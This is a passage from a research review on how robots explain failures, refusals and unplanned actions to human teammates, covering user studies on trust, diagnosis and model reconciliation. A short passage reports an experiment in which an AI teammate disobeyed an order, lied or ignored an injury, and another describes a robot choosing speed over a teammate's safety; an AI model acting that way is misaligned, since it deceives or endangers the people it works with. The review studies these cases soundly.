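The 70 participants first diagnosed six failures without an explanation, then twelve more in their assigned condition. The researchers excluded ten other people who diagnosed the first six perfectly, because they wanted to study novices.

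They measured improvement between the two stages with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For hidden objects, precision is the share of a person's "hidden" answers that are right, and recall is the share of hidden objects that the person identifies:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The twelve failures included two for each cause. Someone who answered "hidden" for both hidden objects and both absent ones would have 100% recall but 50% precision for that cause, which gives an F1 score of 0.67.

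People who learned the cause improved significantly more at identifying failures than people who learned only the action (p = 0.014) or received no explanation (p = 0.0012). Identifying a failure is easy when the message names its cause, but choosing a remedy takes a further step. For that task, explanations that included the cause were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.007), but the 2021 paper reports no significant advantage over explanations that gave only the action.

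Das and colleagues conclude that the best explanation includes both the cause and the history, but their evidence for including the history is weak. History had no significant overall effect on the choice of remedy (p = 0.25). The paper does report a significant difference between explanations with history and no explanation, but those explanations also named the failed action, and half of them gave the cause. This difference is also hard to reconcile with the overall result, because with three groups, an overall F statistic of 1.38 allows a *t* statistic of at most 1.66 for any pair, and the paper reports 3.19.

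The full message helped people identify both visible problems, such as an object out of reach, and internal robot faults, which leave no sign in the scene. Compared with no explanation, it significantly improved their remedies only for the internal faults.

#### History without a cause

*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023) reports a larger experiment that separated the effects of cause and history more clearly. The analysis covered responses from 238 people who watched a simulated inspection robot fail five missions at a gas station. After each video, participants chose the cause of the failure, read a message from the robot and chose again. The control message only restated the robot's goal.

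Messages that gave the cause significantly improved people's answers, with or without history. Messages without the cause slightly reduced accuracy, though not significantly. Yet people who read about the action and its history, but not the cause, became significantly more confident in their answers. When the robot's battery was low, for example, this message described how the robot had set off, slowed to a stop and been unable to continue, which people had just watched, but left out the battery. Such a message could make a helper less likely to check a wrong diagnosis.

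Trust was highest when the message included both the cause and the history, and was significantly higher than with the control message or the action alone. Participants had just watched the robot fail five times, so their higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated.

### Explanations from a learned model

Das and colleagues wrote the explanations in their first studies by hand. In 2021 they also trained a neural network to turn the robot's state into a sentence containing the failed action, its cause and the history. An encoder converts the names of nearby objects into a list of numbers. The software adds measurements such as the robot's speed, its distance from the target object and the status of each action. A decoder uses all of this to generate the sentence one word at a time.

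The researchers trained ten versions of the network on simulated failures in a kitchen and tested them on 12 simulated failures in an office with different objects. On average, the versions produced exactly the right sentence in 82% of cases. They had trouble distinguishing an object that was too far away from one that was too close to others. This error matters because a helper who believes the sentence will try the wrong remedy.

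The researchers then compared the best version against hand-written explanations and no explanation, using 41 new participants. People given generated explanations improved significantly more at identifying failures than people given none (p = 0.0005). For remedies, the gain over no explanation was significant with hand-written explanations (p = 0.038) but just short of significance with generated ones (p = 0.060).

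With 12 to 15 people per group, the study was too small to show that the generated explanations were as effective as the hand-written ones. Das and colleagues conclude that they were, because the two did not differ significantly. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that hand-written explanations could still be better. For identifying failures, their advantage could be about half as large as the generated explanations' gain over no explanation, and for remedies it could be almost as large as that gain. The comparison also favours the network, because the researchers selected the best of the ten versions using the same office failures they showed participants.

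### A physical robot that keeps failing

Participants in these studies diagnosed failures on a screen and never had to carry out a remedy. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 55 people work beside a Baxter, a physical robot with two arms. None had worked physically with a robot before. In each of four rounds, the participant put four household objects on a table and the robot tried to move them to a shelf. The researchers programmed three kinds of failure:

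- Pick: the object did not fit in the gripper, so the participant had to hand it to the robot.
- Carry: the object was too heavy, so the participant had to take it from the robot and put it on the shelf.
- Place: the destination was out of reach, so the participant had to take the object and put it there.

The robot shook its head after every failure and usually gave an explanation at one of three levels. At the low level, it named the failed action and made a short request, such as "Place it for me." The medium level added the cause. The high level also included the last successful action and a more specific request, in this case to put the object on the part of the shelf the robot could not reach. If the participant did not resolve the failure, the robot repeated itself up to five times.

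#### Success depended on the kind of failure

Everyone resolved the pick failure in the first round, whatever the robot told them. People can easily see when an object won't fit in a gripper, and the remedy is obvious.

The place failure was harder to resolve. Only 2 of the 11 people with low-level explanations resolved it, compared with 20 of the 33 with high-level ones, a significant difference. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people understood the robot needed help but put the object on the upper shelf instead of the lower one. Only the high-level request mentioned a shelf location that the robot could not reach, so the improvement may have come from a clearer instruction rather than from information about the cause or history.

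For the carry failure, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the low level, 6 of 11 with the medium and 32 of 33 with the high. People with the medium level were also slower than both other groups. The researchers suggest that extra information can hinder people if it does not indicate a remedy. But only three more people succeeded with the low level than with the medium level, which could easily be chance. Only the difference between the medium and high levels was significant.

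Participants did not notice how much the explanations differed in usefulness. Satisfaction with the explanation did not differ significantly between the three levels after the first round, or between the groups in the last two rounds. Each participant had heard only one level when they gave their first ratings, so people with the low level did not know what the robot had left out.

#### Repeating an explanation or shortening it

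A robot that keeps failing in the same way could bore its partner with the same long explanation or confuse them by shortening it. The researchers compared five plans, with 11 people each:

| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Always medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Always high | High | High | High | High |
| Slow reduction | High | Medium | Low | Head shake only |
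| Rapid reduction | High | Low | Low | Low |

Repeating a message did not make up for missing information. In both the third and fourth rounds, only 2 of the 11 people on the always-low plan resolved the place failure, the same number as at the start. On the always-high plan, 8 of 11 resolved it in each of these rounds.

Khanna and colleagues recommend starting with a full explanation and shortening it later. In the third round, people given the low-level message resolved more place failures if they had heard the full explanation earlier, but the difference was not significant. The researchers rejected their hypothesis that reducing the detail would work better than always giving the low-level message. They report that people on the rapid-reduction plan resolved the place failure faster, but the overall test printed for this result has the same figures as the test for satisfaction, apparently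 by mistake.

They also conclude that shortening the explanations worked about as well as always giving them in full. The groups were too small to show this, since a sizeable loss could have gone undetected. Removing speech altogether had a clearer drawback. When people on the slow-reduction plan got only a head shake in the fourth round, significantly fewer resolved the place failure, even though they had encountered it several times.

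Another in-person experiment supports using speech. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) tested four ways of communicating failures with 24 people. Participants preferred speech to non-verbal and visual cues in terms of similarity to humans. Images projected into the workspace had about the same effect as other non-verbal cues.

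#### Choosing the level from a person's reactions

A robot could also watch its partner and shorten the explanation only when the partner seems ready. *REFLEX Dataset* (Khanna, Naoum and colleagues, 2025) records how the 55 participants reacted, including their facial expressions, gaze, speech and posture. Software that estimates emotions from faces detected less confusion after pick failures than after carry or place failures, which fits the perfect success rate for picking.

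In *Adapting Robot's Explanation for Failures Based on Observed Human Behavior*, Naoum, Khanna and colleagues (2025) used these data to predict confusion. Some people looked puzzled while the robot explained a failure but less so once it told them what to do. The researchers therefore counted someone as confused if the signs of confusion were strong at that point, had just increased, or had risen earlier and not gone away.

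Their model predicted confusion from the person's earlier and current reactions, the type of failure and whether the explanation was about to become shorter. It was right in 89.5% of cases involving people whose data was not used in training. That is only 10 percentage points better than never predicting confusion, which would have been right 79.5% of the time because only 20.5% of cases involved confusion.

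The proposed robot would choose its next explanation in three steps:

1. If the model predicts no confusion with less detail, reduce the detail.
2. Otherwise, if it predicts no confusion at the current level, keep that level.
3. If it predicts confusion even at the current level, add detail.

Naoum and colleagues applied this rule to the recorded sessions. It recommended more detail in 56 cases, and the person became confused in 50 of them. When it recommended less detail and the robot had given less, 47 of 49 people were not confused.

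These results show that the rule can identify people who are likely to be confused, but not that more detail would have helped them, because no plan in the original experiment increased the level of detail. The measure of confusion is also uncertain, since it came from software that analysed participants' faces, not from their own reports. A live test would have to show that people resolve failures more often or faster when the robot adjusts its explanations.

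### Before or after the failure

A robot may be able to predict that a step will fail and ask for help immediately instead of wasting time trying it. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, compared explanations given before and after failures, using videos of a physical Fetch robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a caddy, a small tray for gearbox parts.

The robot followed a behaviour tree, a program that divides a task into subgoals and actions. The tree records which action failed, but not why. The robot can therefore report that it could not pick up the screw because it could not detect it, but it cannot explain why detection failed. To identify causes earlier, the researchers added monitors called assumption checkers, which test the conditions that actions depend on. For example, a checker detects that the caddy is out of reach before the robot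 tries to place the screw.

Each of the 186 online participants watched three videos with different failures: an empty screw bin, a bin that the experimenter moved, and a caddy out of reach. Each video used a different kind of message. The basic message was "I could not complete my task." The reactive message came after the failure and named the subgoal and the failed action. The proactive message came before the robot attempted the action and named the condition that would make it fail.

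| | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause, empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause, moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause, caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| "Explained at an appropriate time" (1 to 7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| People who preferred it | 7 | 49 | 127 |

The proactive message was significantly better than the others on every measure in the table. But it was also the only one that gave the cause, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from speaking earlier. Giving the cause probably explains most of the improvement in diagnosis. When the bin was empty, 52% of people who heard the reactive message answered that the robot could not detect the screws in the bin. They had believed the robot, but a helper who acted on this answer might check the camera instead of refilling the bin.

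Content may also have affected the timing ratings. The basic and reactive messages both came after the failure, yet people rated the reactive message's timing as significantly more appropriate, perhaps because they were more willing to wait for an informative message. When LeMasurier and colleagues asked whether the robot should have explained sooner, however, these two messages did not differ significantly, and the proactive message still did better. This suggests that people valued the earlier warning itself.

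To separate the two effects, an experiment would need a late message that names the cause and an early one that does not. Participants would also need to help the robot themselves, because having them watch a video cannot show whether an early warning saves time. An early warning may also be unnecessary, since the robot might have solved the problem alone. One participant thought it reasonable for the robot to troubleshoot before reporting a problem.

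### Requests for help in the age of language models

Language models can write failure explanations without templates, but researchers still test many of these systems without the people who would have to fix the failures. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) notes that researchers usually score such diagnoses with a classifier, by similarity to a reference text, or with another language model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), for example, reports that 78% of its system's recovery suggestions were correct and leaves a user study to future work.

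Two experiments from 2026 involved people. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a language model planned the actions of a robot that collected rubbish. Without help, the robot tended to repeat failed actions, and sometimes kept searching for an object without noticing it had dropped it. It made more progress when it could ask a participant for help after recognising a failure. The study compared this robot with a fully automatic one and with remote control, so it supports asking for help but does not show how the robot should word its request.

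*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) tested the wording of a robot's requests for help by measuring whether people could act on them. In an online game, a speaker wrote a request on the robot's behalf, and a listener tried to choose the best action. Listeners differed in how much they knew about the scene, the robot's parts and its controls. Experts succeeded 76.2% of the time and novices 47.9%. When a language model wrote the requests, experts succeeded 73.9% of the time and novices 57.5%, narrowing the gap from about 28 points to 16.

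## Explaining refusals and unexpected actions in rescue missions

A robot can work correctly and still not do what its teammate asks. For example, a firefighter calls the robot over, but it stays with a trapped bystander whom the firefighter cannot see. Without an explanation, the firefighter may think the robot is broken or doesn't care about the team's goals. Researchers who study such cases often divide trustworthiness into three beliefs: ability (the robot can do its job), benevolence (it acts in the person's interest) and integrity (it follows principles the person accepts). A technical fault mainly casts doubt on the robot's ability, while a refusal can also cast doubt on its benevolence and integrity.

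### A robot that declines to help

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people to search a burning building in a computer game with a robot teammate. Players could put out half the fires alone and needed the robot for the other half. Between calls for help, the robot followed its own search route, often out of the player's sight.

Halfway through the 20-minute game, the robot declined to help with a shared fire because it was leading another character out of the building, which the player could not see. Nineteen players read only "I'm busy." The other 19 read that the robot couldn't come right now because it first had to help someone evacuate. In both versions, the robot became available again after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same.

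Questionnaires before and after the game could have missed a drop in trust that lasted only a few minutes, so the researchers also asked players, on a screen shown nine times during the game, to rate their current trust in the robot from 1 to 10. The fifth screen appeared at the refusal and the others after the team had put out a fire.

| Average trust (1 to 10) | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
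| Fourth rating, before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Fifth rating, at the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| Ninth rating, end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Share of the drop recovered by the end | 51% | 98% |

The difference at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.026). If one player were drawn at random from each group, the player who had received a reason would report more trust about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

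#### Why the reason helped only later

Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and only later consider the reason. Another possible explanation is the timing of the fifth rating, which players gave while they still faced a fire they could not put out alone and had no evidence that the robot was telling the truth. The robot then came back, as the word "first" had implied it would. The reason may have restored trust only because the robot's return supported it. To test this, researchers would need a robot that gives the same reason but does not return.

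The two messages also differ in more than the reason they give. "I'm busy" is curt and doesn't suggest that the robot will return. A fairer comparison would use a polite refusal in which the robot promises to come soon but doesn't mention the evacuation.

With 19 people per group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A rough calculation from the published p-value puts the true difference at the end between 0.2 and 3.2 points. If the ratings varied as much at the refusal as at the end, the reason could have reduced the initial drop by up to 2 points without the study detecting it, so the similar drops don't show that the reason had no immediate effect.

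A 20-item trust questionnaire gave weaker support. Between the start and end of the session, scores fell by 6.35 points out of 100 in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 in the group that received a reason. Webb and colleagues treat only the first fall as a real decline because its p-value was 0.047 and the other was 0.090, but the two falls are almost the same size. They also compared the same people's scores before and after using a test designed for separate groups. A test for repeated measurements might have found both declines significant.

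Players who received a reason rated the robot higher after the game than before it on having integrity and acting as part of the team, while these ratings fell in the other group. This pattern is consistent with the reason protecting players' belief in the robot's intentions, but the paper reports no significance test for either item.

The players had to use the robot for shared fires, so the study doesn't show whether those who distrusted it would otherwise have stopped calling it. The study also ended too soon to show whether the "I'm busy" group would eventually have regained its earlier trust. That group had already regained half of its lost trust without an explanation, as the robot kept helping.

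### Leaving the planned route

A robot can also surprise its teammate by changing a plan. In *Explanations and trust*, Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023) showed 148 people online videos of a search-and-rescue robot that followed its planned path in one search and left it in another. The robot and its human partner discussed each search afterwards, and the researchers varied how the robot explained the detour. Trust in the robot fell after the detour, as did ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity. Participants also held the robot more responsible and the human less. The declines were smallest when the robot's explanation showed that it was aware of its surroundings.

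In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) had 82 people accompany a four-legged robot on a simulated military mission. The team had to reach a supply drop in time, and participants learned that they must follow the agreed route. In a training mission, the robot followed this route across a bridge over a river. In the main mission, it left the route before the river came into view.

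For half the participants, the robot changed route silently. The other half heard short progress updates throughout both missions, and when the robot changed route, it told them that it had detected a faster one because the river had dried up. The robot's perceived trustworthiness fell when it changed route silently but stayed stable when it gave the reason. The gap was 1.2 points on a 7-point scale just after the turn and 0.8 points at the end. Regular updates alone probably did not cause this gap, because the groups had not differed significantly in the training mission, when the same half had also heard updates. Participants who heard the robot's messages did not report a higher workload.

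This explanation prevented the initial drop in trust, while the one in the firefighting game did not. This may be because a faster route served the participants' own goal and had not yet disadvantaged them, whereas the player in the firefighting game had to wait for help while the robot served someone else. The comparison is tentative because the two studies measured trust with different scales.

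#### When the explanation turns out to be wrong

At the end of the mission, half of each group learned that the new route had brought them to the supply drop two minutes early. The other half learned that the robot's explanation had been wrong. The riverbed had not fully dried up, and quicksand had blocked the way, so the mission had failed.

Failure lowered trust substantially. After people learned the outcome, those whose mission had failed rated the robot an average of 1.6 points lower than those whose mission had succeeded. The researchers found no sign that explanations changed this effect. Final trust did not differ significantly between people who had heard the mistaken explanation and people whose silent robot had chosen a good route.

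An explanation may therefore protect trust even when the robot's judgement was poor. Each group had only 20 or 21 people, so the study could have missed an extra loss of trust caused by the false explanation. It also ended before participants could decide whether to believe the robot's next report.

### Belief in the robot's competence and intentions

The robots in these experiments usually had reasons that their teammates could approve of. But in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested a reason that revealed a willingness to put the teammate at risk. Forty-four students each followed a partner through two simulated military missions. Half followed a human soldier, and half followed a four-legged robot. The partner was supposed to detect explosives and lead the student around them, but in each mission an explosive went off a few metres ahead,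 without injuring anyone.

In one mission, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both messages acknowledged that the participant had been in danger. The average ratings of the robot were:

| Explanation and belief (1 to 5) | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
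|---|---|---|---|
| Chose speed: ability | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Chose speed: benevolence | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Chose speed: integrity | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Weak sensor: ability | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Weak sensor: benevolence | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The researchers found no differences between the robot and the human soldier. They concluded that, across both partners, the sensor explanation repaired all three beliefs, while the choice explanation repaired only belief in the partner's ability. That repair was incomplete, as ability ratings stayed more than a point below their original level.

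When the robot explained its choice, its benevolence rating fell by another 0.6 points. Participants could assume until then that the explosion was an accident, but now they knew that the robot had accepted a risk to them in order to save time.

Every participant heard an explanation in both missions, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion rather than from the explanation. But both missions included this quiet period, so it cannot easily account for why benevolence changed in opposite directions.

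The lower rating may also be more accurate. A soldier who follows a robot that puts speed before safety needs to know that it does, and an explanation that hid this would produce misplaced trust. The rise in perceived ability after the sensor explanation is harder to justify, because the robot had just reported that it could not reliably detect explosives. People may have given it credit for knowing what went wrong, although this knowledge would not help it detect the next explosive.

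An explanation can also reduce trust by drawing attention to bad conduct. In an online experiment with 156 participants, explanations increased trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order but reduced trust in one that had lied. When the AI had ignored a teammate's injury, people considered it more effective if it explained why.

Giving a reason can restore some belief in a robot's competence by showing that the robot acted deliberately instead of malfunctioning. The reason's effect on belief in the robot's intentions seems to depend on whether the teammate accepts the robot's priority. The robot in the firefighting game put saving a person ahead of its teammate's request, which made the player wait briefly, and its integrity rating rose. The robot that chose speed exposed its teammate to an explosion, and its integrity rating did not recover.

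When the robot left its route to cross the dry river without explanation, ratings of its ability and integrity fell. These ratings were higher when it gave a reason. Benevolence ratings did not change significantly over the mission, with or without a reason, so there was no significant loss for an explanation to repair. In the videos by Lyons and colleagues, an unexpected detour also lowered benevolence ratings, so the same kind of action can affect different beliefs about a robot in different settings.

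### When the partners depend on each other

A robot's refusal is a bigger problem when the person cannot finish the job alone. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) varied how much participants depended on the robot in a simulated rescue task. Each of the 72 participants completed two missions with a virtual robot called RescueBot. They had up to ten minutes to search nine areas for eight injured people and animals and deliver them in a set order.

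In the low-interdependence mission, each partner had four victims to rescue and a separate drop-off point. In the high-interdependence mission, the partners shared one list of victims and one drop-off point. RescueBot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls, so it needed the participant's help.

Each participant worked with one of four versions of RescueBot:

- Silent: it only asked for help when it needed it.
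- What: it also reported its actions, discoveries and decisions.
- What and why: it added reasons, for example that the participant should pick up a victim because RescueBot was forbidden to carry critically injured adults.
- Adaptive: it gave most reasons only once, and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes.

People trusted all three talking versions significantly more than the silent one and felt they understood them better. Adding reasons to the reports did not significantly increase either rating further. The trust questionnaire mostly covered qualities such as reliability, predictability and efficiency, so it barely measured whether people believed RescueBot had good intentions. Workload did not differ significantly between the four versions.

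#### Knowing what the robot is doing

The researchers paused each mission twice and asked eight questions about RescueBot, such as where it was and which victims it had found. The average scores were:

| Correct answers | Silent | What | What and why | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low interdependence | 18% | 42% | 47% | 44% |
| High interdependence | 56% | 59% | 71% | 69% |

Most questions had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. Participants with a silent partner therefore knew almost nothing about it when they worked separately. All three talking versions of the partner significantly improved participants' scores.

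When the partners depended on each other, only the version that always gave reasons did significantly better than the silent one. This is weak evidence for repeating every reason, because the adaptive version scored only two percentage points lower.

Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to a robot when they depend on it, which would explain why everyone scored higher in the high-interdependence mission. But three of the eight questions differed between the missions. In the high-interdependence mission, the researchers asked which victims RescueBot could not carry or identify, and even the silent version revealed this when it asked for help. In the low-interdependence mission, they asked what RescueBot would do next, which is probably harder to answer. The paper reports only total scores, so it doesn't show whether explanations helped people predict the robot.

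#### Trust, workload and team performance

Participants trusted RescueBot less and performed worse in the high-interdependence mission. Their average workload rose from 34.5 to 39.4 out of 100. But RescueBot was also less capable in this mission, so it is unclear whether its lower capability or people's greater dependence on it reduced their trust.

The version of RescueBot had no significant effect on team performance, which combined the time left, the share of victims rescued and the share delivered in the right order. Teams performed better when the participant knew more about what RescueBot was doing, especially in the high-interdependence mission, where each additional percentage point on the awareness questions was associated with a performance score 0.27 points higher. If greater awareness caused the better performance, the 15-point lead of the "what and why" group over the silent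 group would add about 4 points to the performance score, an effect that would be easy to miss with about 18 people per group. Alternatively, people who were good at the task may have had more attention to spare for RescueBot.

Reasons did affect how participants divided the work. The researchers measured reliance as the share of victims that the participant found first but RescueBot rescued. Reliance was higher with the "what and why" and adaptive versions than with the silent one, and higher with the adaptive version than with the "what" version, which reported only what RescueBot was doing. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that one message may have caused these differences. When RescueBot was moving to an area, the "what" version reported only that, while the versions that gave reasons added which victim RescueBot was going to pick up. A participant who knew this could leave that victim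 to RescueBot and look for the next one.

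## Explanations that correct a teammate's mistaken picture of the task

Even the adaptive version of RescueBot chose its messages based on the time left and what it had already said, without estimating what its partner believed. A robot can say less if it works out where a person's picture of the task is wrong and corrects only that. The person may be wrong about the surroundings, for example if a corridor has collapsed since the map was drawn, or about the goal, for example if they have overlooked a rule. The robots below mostly treat their own picture of the task as correct and try to change the person's, whereas the scouts that learned their commander's priorities changed their own.

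### Model reconciliation

A robot that explains a plan in terms of its own knowledge may not convince someone whose knowledge differs. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model, which consists of the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost.

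The robot's plan π is the cheapest one in its own model. It looks wrong to a person whose model, Mᴴ, contains a cheaper one:

C(π, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ)

C is the cost of the plan in that model, and C* is the cost of the cheapest plan. An explanation is complete if π is the cheapest plan in the corrected model M′:

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that makes the robot's plan the best one under that model. To find it, the software starts with the person's model, tries corrections from the robot's model one at a time, and checks whether the robot's plan has become the best.

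For example, with invented numbers, a robot in a damaged building has to reach a victim while a commander outside follows its plan on an old map. The map shows a west corridor that takes 4 minutes and an east corridor that ends at a wall. Rubble now blocks the west corridor, but the east wall has collapsed, so the robot can get through that way in 6 minutes. The map also omits a jammed storeroom door and a broken window. When the robot goes east, the commander thinks it is heading for a dead end. It could give three explanations:

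| Explanation | Corrections | What the commander can now work out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan patch (differences in the plan's own actions) | The east wall has collapsed | The plan works, but going west still looks 2 minutes faster |
| Minimally complete | The east wall has collapsed, and rubble blocks the west corridor | The plan is the best one |
| Model patch (every difference) | Both of these, plus the door and the window | The plan is the best one, but half the message is irrelevant |

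The robot could also avoid explaining by doing what the commander expects, which the researchers call explicable planning. If the robot needed 10 minutes to clear the rubble, the west route would take 14 minutes instead of 6.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more about the robot. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, the Fetch robot must tuck in its arm and lower its body before driving, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm also lowers the body. Someone who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block and drive away. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan to tuck its arm first look right. But if they later learn that driving also requires a lowered body, and still don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. A longer kind of explanation, called monotonic, prevents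 this by including every difference between the person's picture of the task and the robot's that could later make the plan look wrong.

The method assumes that the robot knows the person's model of the task and that the person can find the best plan under that model as well as the robot can. Later research has relaxed the first assumption. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes work by Sreedharan on explanations that fit a whole set of models the person might have. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) suggests that a robot can approximate the person's model from past interactions.

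### Judging a robot's plan on an outdated map

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with simulated rescue maps in a user study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, presented at HRI in 2019. In the first experiment, 22 people took the robot's role. They saw 12 plans, each with the true map and a teammate's faulty map, and marked corrections that would convince the teammate that the plan was the best.

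Most of the 12 people who received no extra instructions listed all the differences between the maps. Most of the 10 who were told to use as little information as possible gave minimally complete explanations. This shows that people can find such explanations, but not that they would choose them unprompted. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so listing everything took little effort. Some participants also added written notes, and some compared the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives, which the method does not do.

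In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and decided whether it was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could skip a map without losing points or give up 5 points for an explanation.

People who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because after a complete explanation the correct answer was always that the plan was the best one. A few maps were more demanding because the plan patch showed only that the plan would work. Participants generally recognised this and answered "workable", which the researchers counted as correct. The plan was actually the best one, so the incomplete explanation led careful readers to underrate it.

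All participants had access to explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations improved people's judgement. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But all the robot's plans were workable, and the study did not test whether people would have noticed a bad one.

The researchers also compared the robot's best plan with the plan a person would expect and with a compromise between the two:

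| Robot's plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the robot's model | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best in the person's model | None | 16 |

When the robot did what people expected, its plan therefore had almost three times the cost of its best plan, and people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged them to ask, because an explanation that guarantees a correct answer is worth 5 points to anyone who is less than 93% sure. The researchers had also threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans were impossible.

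People asked for explanations less often when the plan matched their own map, but the exact rates are doubtful. The paper's counts for this comparison add up to 447 plans, but 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324.

### RARE: naming the missing part of the reward

In model reconciliation, the robot defends its own plan. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, designed a robot that explains why its teammate's next move is a mistake. Their method, Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE), assumes that the teammate acts sensibly but doesn't know part of the reward. It works as follows:

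1. The designer divides the reward into parts, such as a bonus for finishing and a penalty for breaking a rule. The software trains a policy for each combination of parts that the teammate might know.
2. It compares the teammate's moves with these policies to estimate which parts the teammate knows.
3. A POMDP weighs the benefit of a correction against the cost of interrupting the task.
4. The software simulates where the teammate's current policy will lead. It then adds one missing part at a time and selects the one that would improve the result most.
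5. A template states the teammate's action, the failure it will cause and the missing part of the reward.

The paper's example is a grid with a reward of 10 points in the top left corner and 100 in the top right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who knows only about the smaller reward moves left 90% of the time, and a person who knows about both moves left 10% of the time. The probability of two moves to the left is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first person and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the second, so a robot that sees two such moves should mention the 100 points.

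#### A warning with and without a reason

Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people who each solved a colour puzzle with Sawyer, a robot arm. Each person and the robot filled a six-by-six grid with coloured blocks, working from opposite sides towards the middle. Every row needed six different colours, and no block could touch another of the same colour, even diagonally. A move could look valid but make the puzzle impossible to finish several moves later.

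Participants first put their chosen block in a staging area and solved a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to interrupt. The robot told ten people only that the move they were about to make would lead to failure. It gave another ten the same warning and named the rule the move would eventually break. The remaining six made no such mistakes, so the robot never interrupted them.

Eight of the ten people who heard only the warning made the puzzle impossible to solve, compared with two of the ten who also heard the reason. The researchers had not planned to compare these counts, and the groups were small, but a standard exact test gives p = 0.023. In the survey, people who ignored the bare warning wrote that the move had looked valid and that the robot hadn't explained what was wrong with it. Of the two people who failed despite hearing the reason, one was too absorbed in the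 game to take in the message, and the other had started to treat the robot as a competitor.

People who heard reasons also rated the robot significantly more helpful than people who heard only the warning did, but not significantly more intelligent or sociable.

The robot detected mistakes the same way for both groups, so the experiment isolates the effect of giving a reason. It does not test whether RARE correctly identified what people didn't know. Participants had learned both rules and practised them on test puzzles before the game, so they probably knew the rule but had not seen that their move would break it later. If so, the reason helped by showing them a consequence of their move, not by teaching them something new about the reward.

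The robot knew every solution to the puzzle, so following its advice was always right. The study doesn't show whether a reason would help people reject a mistaken correction or make them more likely to accept it.

#### What RARE cannot correct

A reward with *n* parts has 2ⁿ combinations of known and unknown parts, so 10 parts require 1,024 policies and 20 require more than a million. RARE also accounts only for what the teammate is missing, so it would misinterpret the behavior of someone who was avoiding a penalty that doesn't exist.

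Correcting one part at a time can also leave out useful context. Tabrez (2024), in *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*, gives the example of a first-time visitor told of a fire near Conference Room 3. The visitor may not know where that is, but could act on a message that the north half of the building is on fire. Tabrez's newer method builds such general statements from predicates, as Hayes and Shah did, but uses a faster algorithm to search for the smallest adequate set. Studies with people were still under way in 2024.

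RARE relies on the robot knowing the full reward, so it cannot help when the robot's own knowledge of the reward is incomplete. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) covers that case with a robot that names the task feature it is unsure about and asks a person to demonstrate the right behaviour.

### Showing where to go and showing why

A drone searching alongside a person can tell them where to go next or show them the information behind that advice. Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022), in *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness*, compared the two in a game based on Minesweeper. Nineteen people wore augmented-reality headsets and walked among 45 virtual boxes on the floor, looking for four hidden mines. A virtual drone scanned three squares for each move the participant made, but only the participant could open a box and defuse a mine.

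Everyone played three rounds, one with each display:

- Arrows: a recommended path to the next box to open.
- Heat map: colours showing the probability of a mine in each square.
- Combined: the arrows and the heat map together.

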